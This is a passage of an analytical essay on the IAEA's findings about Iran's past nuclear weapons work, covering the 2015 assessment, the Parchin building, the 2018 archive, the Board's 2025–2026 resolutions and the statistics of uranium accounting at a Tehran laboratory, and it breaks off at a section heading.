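| Hydrodynamic experiments | Information "does not support Iran's statements" on the building at Parchin |
| Computer modelling | "Assesses" that Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in incomplete and fragmented calculations |
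| Neutron initiator | No conclusion; one indicator weaker than the agency had thought |
| Preparing a test | No additional information since 2011 |
| Fitting to a missile | "Has verified" that two workshops exist; no other additional information |
| Firing system | No additional information since 2011 |

The agency used its firmest verb, "verified", for one of its least important claims, because its inspectors had been inside the workshops. "Assesses" expressed a judgement on all the evidence, including information from other states. The agency used it for its most incriminating conclusion, that Iran had modelled a nuclear device. Iran denied ever having done so, but the agency noticed that published Iranian papers and the studies described by member states had matching passages and similar dimensions.

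The agency's statement that it "has not received additional information" means only that it had no new evidence, though it is easy to misread as clearing Iran. The allegations on procurement, test preparations and the firing system remained where they had stood in 2011, when the agency had found them credible overall. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, complain that the agency merely repeated its old evidence for most of the twelve areas, which they blame on Iran's limited cooperation.

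In the section on detonators, the agency's formal conclusion left out the problems it had found with Iran's explanations. Iran told inspectors that it had developed safer detonators after a series of accidents, and listed five. The agency found that these accidents did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. It also cited the needs of its oil industry, but dated these to around 2007. The agency noted that Iran had not explained the reported activities of 2000 to 2003. The formal conclusion stated that the detonators had characteristics relevant to a nuclear device and acknowledged that their civilian and conventional military use was growing.

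The IAEA had "no credible indications" of weapons-relevant activities in Iran after 2009. A few people running computer models would leave little for satellites or inspectors to find, so the absence of indications was weak evidence that the work had stopped, though better evidence that no large programme existed. The agency also had no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with the suspected weapons work.

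The agency was much less cautious in one conclusion, that the activities "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some technical skills. To know that, it would have needed a nearly complete picture of a programme that Iran denied and whose staff, according to the agency's sources, had cleaned or disposed of the equipment. It would have fitted the evidence better to say that the agency had no indication that the work went further.

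### The building at Parchin

The agency had information that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel cylinder at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched an explosives chamber described in Danilenko's publications that could contain the blast of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough for hydrodynamic experiments. Inspectors visited Parchin twice in 2005, but the areas they chose did not include this building.

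The agency asked for access in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and part of the roof, and demolishing five other structures nearby. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, and workers scraped the ground over a wide area.

Kelley doubted both the chamber and the clean-up. In *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, he called the chamber a "white elephant" if it existed at all, too large for tests of a neutron initiator and too small for a full-scale explosion. He thought Iran could not have built a vessel of more than 300 tonnes in the time available. As for the clean-up, he could see only one demolished outbuilding in the images available by early 2013. The ground immediately west of the building was largely untouched, which suggested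 to him ordinary construction. He conceded that the refurbishment might include attempts to clean the inside. In *Next Steps Forward for the IAEA and Iran* (2013), he wrote that cleaning would have made sampling harder, but that traces of uranium are difficult to hide. In a 2016 SIPRI paper, he still called the vessel "purported".

Amano visited the building on 20 September 2015, after Iran had agreed to sampling under the Road-map. He saw no chamber, but did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Iran maintained that the building had always been a store for chemicals used in making explosives. The samples contained no explosive compounds or precursors that would indicate such long-term storage. When Iran produced an aerial photograph to contest the agency's satellite images, the agency obtained new images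 from different sources, which supported the earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000.

The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The agency mentioned them only in a footnote and rightly judged that they were too few to show a connection with nuclear material, since two particles could have come in on someone's shoes or tools. But the refurbishment could have removed many others, so the result did not show that Iran had never used uranium there.

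The same refurbishment weakens the case against Iran's account of the building. Workers who replaced walls and washed floors could have removed traces of uranium as well as of stored chemicals. The satellite images are better evidence because later work at the site could not change images taken in 2000. Together they made it very likely that a chamber had stood there and that Iran was hiding the building's purpose, but they did not show what experiments, if any, Iran had carried out inside.

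The agency stated that its information did not support Iran's account and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened at the site. It rightly did not treat the alterations as proof of weapons work, since Iran may have had other secrets to protect at a military site. Still, Iran lost very little by making them. It made the site much harder to investigate and admitted inspectors more than three years after their first request, and the agency reached few conclusions about the experiments.

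### How the Board closed the file

The six powers that had negotiated the nuclear deal (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) all sat on the Board and wanted the question settled before the deal took effect. In October, before the agency had finished its assessment, an Iranian envoy said the deal required the six powers to introduce a resolution aimed at closing the past issues, according to Tasnim News Agency's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015). Chin and Lincy quote a senior Iranian official who warned, days before the assessment appeared, that Iran could not implement the deal "without the closure of the file".

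The six powers that had negotiated the nuclear deal with Iran agreed on a draft resolution before the Board met, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future*, and the Board adopted the resolution by consensus on 15 December. The resolution, published as the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), "notes" Amano's assessment. It also notes that Iran had completed the Road-map's activities on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board neither endorsed Amano's conclusions nor decided whether the conduct he described was noncompliance. It agreed to terminate twelve earlier resolutions, including the 2005 finding of noncompliance, once inspectors had verified that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal.

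There was a legal argument for making no finding. A safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, and the agency had found no credible indication of diversion. Detonator research and computer modelling do not clearly breach such an agreement, whatever their purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Iran to make a nuclear weapon but is much less specific about how much preparation is allowed. Iran could therefore have done nearly everything the agency described without clearly breaching its safeguards agreement.

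Parchin was different because Iran had obstructed inspectors whom the Security Council had ordered it to admit. The Board could have recorded that Iran's explanation was probably false and still closed the item, much as it had found Libya noncompliant in 2004 without seeking a penalty. Iran would probably have refused such wording, and the six powers had good reason to prefer enforceable limits on Iran's current programme to a verdict on work that had mostly ended twelve years earlier. Closing the item without that wording in December 2015 was a defensible diplomatic choice. *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, objected that Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file.

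Iran presented the closure as vindication in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 7 January 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). Iran pointed out that Amano had never mentioned Article XII.C, the Statute's noncompliance procedure. It listed his favourable conclusions and rejected his claim of a coordinated effort. Iran also used his judgement that the uranium process in the documents was technically flawed to support its charge of forgery, but engineers at an early stage might also produce flawed work. As an example of foreign falsification, Iran cited Operation Merlin, a CIA scheme to pass it flawed weapon designs. That operation shows that an intelligence service was willing to deceive Iran, but not that anyone forged the documents given to the IAEA.

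The Board set a standard of proof for the future, which it had not done in its decisions on South Korea, Iran or Syria. The Director General was to report at any time if he had "reasonable grounds to believe there is an issue of concern". This threshold governs his duty to report, but the Board still did not specify how sure its members must be before they find a breach.

### The archive from Tehran

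On 30 April 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed that Israeli agents had removed part of a secret nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. They took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimate to be a fifth of the archive. Iran denied that the archive was authentic.

Six Harvard researchers examined samples of Iran's nuclear archive in Israel in January 2019. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Iran had an approved and budgeted plan to build five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. By the time Iran halted the effort in 2003, it appears to have completed a weapon design and begun preparing factories for the components, although it still had no highly enriched uranium and hardly any working centrifuges. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues conclude that the IAEA's 2015 assessment that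 the work had not gone beyond studies "was not correct".

The archive also contained many photographs of the explosives chamber at Parchin. Iran had used it for experiments connected with the weapons programme, perhaps more to test neutron initiators than to simulate a whole bomb. A second chamber had equipment for taking flash X-rays of explosions. Kelley was therefore wrong to doubt the chamber, though he may have been partly right that it was of limited use for full-scale tests. He had also asked why the agency showed no interest in a large tunnel complex about five kilometres away. According to the archive, Iran had dug a tunnel complex at Parchin for casting and machining uranium parts, and Western intelligence had seen a tunnel there without recognising its purpose. Kelley may have meant a different tunnel.

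Other parts of the 2015 assessment look too cautious or mistaken. The agency had concluded that activities after 2003 were "not part of a coordinated effort", but the archive documents describe leaders dividing the remaining research into open work with a civilian explanation and covert work without one. The agency had drawn no conclusion on neutron initiators, but the archive describes explosive tests of them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Shock Wave Generator for Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program* finds that the archive confirms and adds to the evidence the agency had assembled about a decade earlier on the system for setting off the explosive at many points. The archive contains almost nothing on the years after the mid-2000s, so it cannot confirm or refute the statement about the period after 2009.

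Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that Israeli officials chose the samples they saw, and that their group had neither Farsi speakers nor experts in authentication. They could not rule out evidence in Iran's favour elsewhere in the archive. Even so, they found the material's scope, detail and fit with public records convincing. Porter had accused Israel of forging the alleged studies, and anyone who accepts his theory can extend it to the archive. But the forgers would then have had to produce over 100,000 pages and files, with photographs and videos, and give complete copies to the IAEA and the American, British and French governments for checking. Forgery on that scale is much less likely than a real weapons programme, and if the programme was real, the earlier documents are also much more likely to be genuine.

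The agency underestimated the programme mainly because it lacked the best evidence. Israeli officials told the group that another reason was Iran's penetration of the IAEA. They said the archive shows that Iran sometimes knew in advance what inspectors would ask or which sites they would want to visit. The group does not report seeing those documents. If the claim is true, Iran's answers and the condition of the sites it opened were weaker evidence than the agency could have known.

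The day after Netanyahu's announcement, the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 conclusions, noted that the Board had closed the issue, and declined to discuss any new information in public. Its inspectors began reopening some of these questions in 2019.

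## The IAEA's findings on Iran, 2019 to 2026

The questions that inspectors reopened in 2019 were about uranium, which Iran's safeguards agreement plainly requires it to declare. The agreement did not cover much of the weapons research that the IAEA had assessed in 2015. The agency found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared places and spent years asking Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance for failing to cooperate, but it did not find that Iran was building a weapon. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so the agency now knows much less than it did when the Board voted.

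### From the particles to the report of May 2025

In 2018 and 2019, after Israel took the archive from Tehran, the agency re-examined all its information on Iran's nuclear work. It then asked to visit places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, an open-air store in Tehran, in 2019, and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020. Grossi reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at all three.

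"Man-made" means that someone had processed the uranium, so it had not come from ordinary soil. Such particles are strong evidence that nuclear material, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at a place, but they do not show how much there was, when it arrived or who brought it. The agency relied on documents, satellite images and information from other governments to answer those questions.

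The Board adopted four resolutions between June 2020 and June 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) reports that in November 2022 the Board told Iran to explain the uranium credibly, disclose where the material and equipment now were, hand over whatever information the agency needed, and grant access. Iran promised in March 2023 to cooperate, but the main questions remained open. In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025 as a 22-page report, GOV/2025/25. Cyprus Mail's *Damning report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) observed that many of the findings were old but that the agency now stated its conclusions more firmly.

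### The evidence at four undeclared places

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) goes through Grossi's report site by site. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council and thought the agency should have written more about Iran's weapons work, so their comments need to be kept apart from the agency's conclusions. Iran's replies are in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the agency circulated to member states on 3 June.

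The evidence was strongest for Varamin. The agency concluded that Iran had run a secret pilot plant there between 1999 and 2003 to convert uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment. Around the end of 2003, staff cleaned out the plant, sorted the equipment by level of contamination and packed it into 13 containers, five of which they considered essential. Iran says the site produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004, when production became unprofitable. Inspectors found no trace of the salt. Iran reasonably replies that this does not prove the salt was never made there, but salt production would not explain the uranium found there.

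Turquzabad mattered most for the present because the agency concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 until 2018, including containers from Varamin, and had then moved it somewhere unknown. Satellite images showed containers coming and going. Iran describes Turquzabad as a district of ordinary warehouses for detergents, food, tyres and scrap. It denies that any container left intact, and showed the agency a film of how quickly workers can cut one up. It also complains that the agency relies on a single poor satellite image to connect Varamin with Turquzabad. Some of the uranium found there was enriched to as much as 18%, and neither side could explain its origin.

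At Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of the weapons programme in Tehran, the agency had no particles. Iran cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004. According to Albright and colleagues, the clearance was so thorough that inspectors could not take samples that June. The agency nevertheless concluded that in 2003 people there had "drilled, processed and used" natural uranium at least twice to make neutron initiators, which they tested inside scaled-down implosion systems. In 2015 it had drawn no conclusion about such initiators. It now also linked the uranium metal to a Tehran laboratory whose uranium accounts did not balance.

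The agency concluded that in 2003 Iran carried out four tests with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems at Marivan, an outdoor site for testing explosives. It also concluded that Iran was planning a "cold test", in which a complete device contains natural or depleted uranium instead of bomb fuel, but did not know whether that test took place. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, Iran attributed the uranium particles found at Marivan to another state that had once run a mine and a chemical laboratory there. The agency called this explanation "possible" and in May 2023 had no further questions about the particles.

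The agency's most alarming account of weapons work concerned the site where its evidence of undeclared uranium was weakest. It listed Marivan and Lavisan-Shian as "no longer outstanding", but warned that this did not mean "resolved". In practice it had stopped asking about them, either because an innocent explanation was possible or because there was nothing left to inspect.

Published accounts disagree on which three places were part of Iran's undeclared programme. In his statement, Grossi named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. The Board's resolution of 12 June names Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Albright and colleagues take the report to mean Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, with Turquzabad used to store what was left. The Board's list fits the uranium evidence best. If Grossi's list is right, Iran also failed to declare nuclear material at Marivan, which is hard to reconcile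 with the agency's acceptance that another state might have left it there.

### Three findings in one resolution

The IAEA Board adopted the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution contains three findings, and each needed different proof.

| Paragraph | What the Board found | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
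| 3 | Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities are noncompliance | Inspectors had good reason to ask, and Iran did not answer credibly |
| 4 | The agency is "not able to verify" that Iran has diverted no nuclear material | The agency could not account for some of the material |
| 5 | The lack of assurance that the programme is peaceful raises questions for the Security Council | Grossi could not give the assurance, and this mattered for international peace |

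Paragraph 3 of the resolution, the only one that uses the word "non-compliance", bases the finding on Iran's failure to cooperate. The Board could have based it on Iran's failure to declare nuclear material, since Grossi had reached that conclusion and the Board noted it in the preamble, but the failure to cooperate was easier to prove. The agency had its own record of the questions it had asked, the answers it had received and the sites Iran had cleaned before inspectors could examine them, and this evidence did not depend on whether the archive was genuine.

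The IAEA had another reason to doubt Iran's good faith. Albright and colleagues report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. This supports what Israeli officials told the Harvard researchers in 2019.

The finding's weakness is that an honest government might also be unable to give a credible explanation. If an outsider had contaminated a warehouse in Tehran without the government's knowledge, Iran could not have explained the uranium, and the Board would still have called this a failure to cooperate. Paragraph 3 therefore depends on the judgement that Iran was withholding an explanation, which is very likely right given the cleaning of the sites, the contradictory answers and the stolen documents.

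The finding in paragraph 4 needed no such judgement. It concerns a gap in the agency's knowledge, and Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which follows the model agreement, allows the Board to act on such a gap. The gap in June 2025 was fairly narrow. The agency had just concluded, in its annual review for 2024, that the nuclear material Iran had declared remained in peaceful use. It could not trace undeclared material left over from the early 2000s, which Iran might have used up or mixed with declared material, or might still be hiding.

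Paragraph 5, which invokes Article III.B.4 of the Statute, required the least proof. Grossi had written that he could not provide assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The Board only had to agree that this was a matter for the Security Council, which it could have done even if Iran had broken no rule.

None of the three findings was that Iran was building a nuclear weapon or had decided to build one. In the report on which they rested, the agency said it had "no credible indications" of a current undeclared structured nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that American intelligence agencies also thought Iran was not pursuing a weapon. A government could therefore accept the entire resolution and still think it unlikely that Iran was making a bomb in June 2025.

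Governments worried most about Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was much closer to bomb fuel than anything found at Varamin. But Iran had declared that uranium, inspectors were checking it, and the safeguards agreement does not forbid enrichment to 60%. The Board expressed concern about the stock in the preamble and made no finding on it.

Experts who agreed on the facts disagreed about whether the Board should vote. Albright and colleagues wanted an immediate referral, arguing that the Board's pressure on Iran in 2005 had strengthened the agency's inquiry. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association thought the violations were clear, but warned that a resolution during talks between Washington and Tehran could wreck them and increase the risk of conflict. The Board took a middle course in paragraph 6 by delaying its report to the Security Council.

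### Iran's objections

In its note, Iran first argues that the absence of any evidence of diversion confirms that its programme is peaceful. Grossi had indeed not reported any diversion. But the annual review that Iran cites covers declared material, while the dispute was over uranium that Iran had never declared. Checking declared material reveals very little about undeclared material. Article 19 also does not require proof of diversion.

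Iran also argues that the Board closed all these matters in December 2015. Davenport answers that the Board then closed its inquiry into weapons research, whereas the new investigation was about accounting for nuclear material, which Iran must do however old the uranium is. She is right about the uranium. The Board could not release Iran from its safeguards agreement by closing an agenda item, and by 2015 the agency had not sampled any of the three places. Iran has a better case about the rest of the report. Four implosion tests at Marivan are weapons research, yet the agency described them at length in a document that was supposed to be about nuclear material.

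The most frequent complaint in the note is that the agency relied on fabricated intelligence from Israel, a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has sabotaged Iranian facilities and killed Iranian scientists. Information from an enemy needs more checking than information from a neutral party, but the agency would be foolish to ignore it, since rivals have the strongest motive to find out what a state is hiding. The agency could check the intelligence on Varamin and Turquzabad against its own samples. It published no comparable evidence for the neutron initiators at Lavisan-Shian or the explosive tests at Marivan, so outsiders have to take its assessment of them largely on trust.

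Inspectors found processed uranium at places that Israeli information had pointed to, which is very hard to explain if the information was false, unless somebody put the uranium there. Iran's claim that the information was forged therefore depends heavily on its claim of sabotage. Sabotage is conceivable, since agents who could empty a warehouse in Tehran in 2018 could perhaps have scattered a few grams of uranium in another. But Iran presented its latest evidence of sabotage on 28 May 2025, three days before the report came out and more than six years after the first samples, and promised supporting documents "in due course".

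Sabotage would also not explain why buildings kept disappearing. Iran gives a separate innocent explanation for each case: a road scheme at Lavisan-Shian, the conversion of a building at Varamin, a landlord's request at Turquzabad, and scrap thieves at Marivan. Any one of these could be true, but it is far less likely that four unrelated causes cleared four places of interest to the inspectors. Sabotage remains a possible but improbable explanation of the uranium.

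Iran's complaint about procedure is stronger. It says that the agency first raised several allegations in the report, including the making of neutron initiators, the uranium metal and the gas cylinders at Varamin, and never gave it a chance to respond. Iran had twelve days between the report and the vote. The complaint does not undermine the finding in paragraph 3, which concerns questions that Iran had been failing to answer since 2019. But the Board repeated the wider conclusions in its preamble, and a court would be unlikely to rely on them before the accused had replied.

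The two sides also disagree about modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, calling it a voluntary measure tied to the nuclear deal. The agency replies that Iran accepted the rule in 2003 and that Article 39 of its safeguards agreement does not let it withdraw on its own. Because Iran accepted the rule twelve years before the deal, the agency's reading is much stronger. The Board underlined the obligation but did not call the breach noncompliance.

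### From the strikes to the Security Council

The agency stopped inspecting when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again suspended its work.

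The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the first attacks began, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. As of June 2026, it did not know how much of this uranium remained or where it was.

On 10 June the Board adopted another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In paragraph 2 it "recalls" that Iran's earlier failures over the undeclared places constitute noncompliance, citing Grossi's report of May 2025. The governments that proposed the resolution also speak of the Board "recalling the non-compliance finding" in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, later reported incorrectly that the Board had "found Iran in noncompliance" in June 2026 because Iran had refused to provide access to the bombed sites and updated reports on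 its material.

The Board is partly responsible for the confusion. In paragraph 3 it regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance" and gave the lack of access to declared uranium as an example. But access to a bombed enrichment plant would not explain old particles at Varamin. The Board mixed a breach it had already found with a refusal it had not yet judged, and readers could easily mistake this for a new finding.

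The Board also reused, almost word for word, the statement that the agency is "not able to verify" that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. In 2025 this referred to remnants of a programme that had ended about twenty years earlier. In 2026 it also covered several hundred kilograms of declared uranium close to weapons grade, which was a far more dangerous gap in the agency's knowledge.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The four sponsors (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany) said the Statute required the Board to report Iran, and that the Board had repeatedly deferred doing so to give Iran time. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, explains that the noncompliance at issue concerned uranium traces and predated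 the war.

Iran's foreign ministry rejected the report, saying the attacks had caused the alleged violations, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot have caused the violations the Board found in 2025, because the Board made that finding before the attacks began. The ministry's argument is a much better answer to the sponsors' speech, which focused on the refusal of access over the previous fifteen months. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi called access "Iran's legal obligation" at a Security Council meeting on 27 October.

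### Whether Iran may keep inspectors out of bombed sites

Iran wrote to the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, later called safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible". According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, he also argued that faulting Iran for the loss of monitoring would confuse cause with effect and blame the victim.

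The argument has some basis in law. Under the customary rules on state responsibility, a state is excused from an obligation for as long as an outside force makes it materially impossible to perform. Nobody could blame Iran for failing to meet its obligations during the weeks of bombing, or while the agency itself judged the country too dangerous for its staff. Collapsed tunnels that may hold unexploded bombs also take time to open.

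By late 2026 that excuse had become less convincing. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, quotes the four Western governments as telling the Board that Grossi saw "no current technical reason" for the lack of access. Those governments are parties to the dispute, and at least one, the United States, has an obvious interest in the answer because it bombed the sites. The agency's own report of June 2026 is better evidence. It lists 13 declared facilities that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect, and Iran opened only the Bushehr power station to inspectors in the months the report covers. Iran still admitted inspectors there at the start of June, although an attack on the site that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

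Some of what the agency wanted did not require entering a damaged building. Iran's agreement requires it to report without delay on material affected by an accident or attack, but it had not done so. The agency also wanted to examine the design of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had disclosed only in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the attacks began. In February 2026 the agency offered to review the design at the offices of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran instead. Iran had said that the plant had been attacked, but that does not explain why its officials could not discuss the design in Tehran.

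Iran's argument that reporting on its enriched uranium would endanger its security is stronger than its argument that reporting is impossible. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran objected to the American president's public threats against its nuclear facilities and to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Iran may fear that telling inspectors where the uranium is would lead to another air raid. But the agency was already using commercial satellite images to watch traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium. An attacker would learn little from a report that the uranium is still there, and if Iran has moved it, the agency needs to know.

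If Iran fears another attack, its refusal to give inspectors access may be only weak evidence that it has a secret weapons plant. Suppose Iran would refuse access 90% of the time if it had taken the uranium to such a plant, and 80% of the time if it only feared another raid. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance of a secret plant before the refusal should then raise that to about 22%. Refusal is usually stronger evidence, because a state at peace has fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

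Article 19 lets the Board count an unresolved question against a state largely because the state controls the evidence. The United States, which had bombed three of the facilities, was among the governments asking the Board to act on the resulting gap in the evidence. It would be unreasonable to hold Iran responsible for the whole gap. The Board could fairly fault Iran for withholding the written report, the design drawings and access to undamaged facilities if it did so in a separate finding with its own reasons, but it has not made one. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

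## The uranium missing from an Iranian laboratory

The IAEA words most of its conclusions about Iran with phrases such as "credible" or "very likely", without stating a probability. The main exception is its accounting for nuclear material. Inspectors measure how much uranium or plutonium a plant holds, compare it with the records, and apply a statistical test to any difference. The agency decides in advance how often the test may raise an alarm when nothing is missing, which gives it a rare numerical standard of proof.

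The Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran shows how much such a test depends on the quality of the measurements. In 2015 the agency attributed a gap in the laboratory's uranium accounts to measurement uncertainty, but in 2024 it told Iran that measurement error could not explain the gap.

### The material balance

A plant's accountants draw up a balance for the period between two stocktakings:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

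Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 left. If the stocktaking finds 105, 5 kilograms are unaccounted for.

The result is almost never exactly zero, even when no uranium has been diverted, because every measurement contains some error. The IAEA usually weighs an item, analyses a small sample to find the percentage of uranium, and multiplies the weight by that percentage. This works well for uniform material, but a small sample can't represent a drum of mixed waste, so inspectors use other methods, which are often much less accurate.

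Statisticians express the typical size of the error as a standard deviation. If the errors in the four quantities are independent, the standard deviation of the whole balance is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If each quantity has a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, the balance has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms.

The agency then needs an alarm threshold, the gap above which it will investigate. The false alarm probability is the chance that the gap exceeds the threshold when nothing is missing. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a threshold of about 1.65 standard deviations gives a false alarm probability of 5%. The detection probability is the chance that the test raises an alarm when a given amount is missing. The table compares two plants that both have a gap of 5 kilograms.

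| | More accurate plant | Less accurate plant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the balance | 2 kg | 4 kg |
| Alarm threshold | 3.3 kg | 6.6 kg |
| Result for a 5 kg gap | Alarm | No alarm |
| Chance of detecting a real loss of 5 kg | About 80% | About 35% |
| Loss that the test would detect 95% of the time | 6.6 kg | 13.2 kg |

The same gap triggers an alarm at one plant but not at the other. The lack of an alarm at the less accurate plant is weak evidence that nothing was taken, because the test would miss a theft of 5 kilograms about two times in three. The agency could catch more thefts by lowering the threshold, but it would then falsely accuse more operators.

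Most alarms can be false even when the test has a false alarm probability of only 5%. Suppose that one balance in 100 hides a real loss of 5 kilograms. Among 10,000 balances at the more accurate kind of plant, the test would detect about 80 of the 100 real losses and raise about 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the agency needs other evidence to conclude that someone took the material.

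### Significant quantities

The agency bases its detection targets on a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency usually accepts a false alarm probability of 5% or less, and it has traditionally aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. For natural uranium, it can reach 95% if the standard deviation of the balance is no more than 3 tonnes.

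Butt (2014), in *The Case of the “Missing” 19.8 kg of Iranian Uranium*, points out that the agency's first estimate of the gap at the Tehran laboratory was only about 0.2% of a significant quantity. That is too little natural uranium to build a bomb, and Butt, a nuclear physicist, thought the agency should have settled the matter quietly with Iranian technicians.

A significant quantity is the wrong measure for weapons research. The Jerusalem Post's *UN may lower estimate of missing Iran uranium* noted in 2012 that natural uranium metal could be relevant to weapons-linked tests, although not to the bomb itself. A few kilograms are more than enough for experiments with neutron initiators. Inspectors could meet their usual targets while material for such experiments went missing.

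### The first discrepancy, 2011 to 2015

Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the laboratory turned a uranium compound into metal without declaring the work. Earlier IAEA reports gave 2002 as the end of the experiments. The agency sealed the remaining metal and waste in 2003. When inspectors checked this material in August 2011, they measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared.

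Iran suggested that the waste held more uranium than the inspectors had measured, and offered to extract the uranium from all of it. Arab News reported that the agency had also asked for records of the experiments and access to the people who had done them. Iran replied that it no longer had the documents and that the staff were no longer available.

The American ambassador to the agency, Glyn Davies, cited information that Iran's military programme had once had "kilogram quantities" of natural uranium metal. He thought the discrepancy might be connected. Butt regarded this as propaganda. He argued that the agency and Iran had agreed on an estimate for the waste when they sealed it, and that inspectors later made a different estimate. Because the seals were intact, he argued, nothing could have been missing.

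He was right that the 2011 figure was weak. With a false alarm probability of 5%, a gap of 19.8 kilograms triggers an alarm only if the standard deviation is below about 12 kilograms. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives an expected error of about 0.2% for the balance of an enrichment plant, but 25% for waste. At 25%, the measurement of 50 kilograms of uranium in waste would alone have a standard deviation of 12.5 kilograms, enough to keep the gap from triggering an alarm.

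The IAEA re-evaluated the information in 2014. In its final assessment of December 2015, it described a "possible discrepancy of several kilogrammes" and judged it to be within the uncertainties of accounting and measurement. The agency mentioned no new measurement of the waste, so it had apparently reinterpreted the data from 2011.

The same report mentioned information from member states that kilograms of uranium metal had been available to the AMAD Plan, Iran's former weapons programme, "although not used". The agency judged that any nuclear material the programme might have had was also too little to distinguish from measurement error. This was a reasonable reading of poor data, but readers could easily mistake it for reassurance, when the accounts were equally compatible with no loss and with the loss of several kilograms.

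### What changed after 2015

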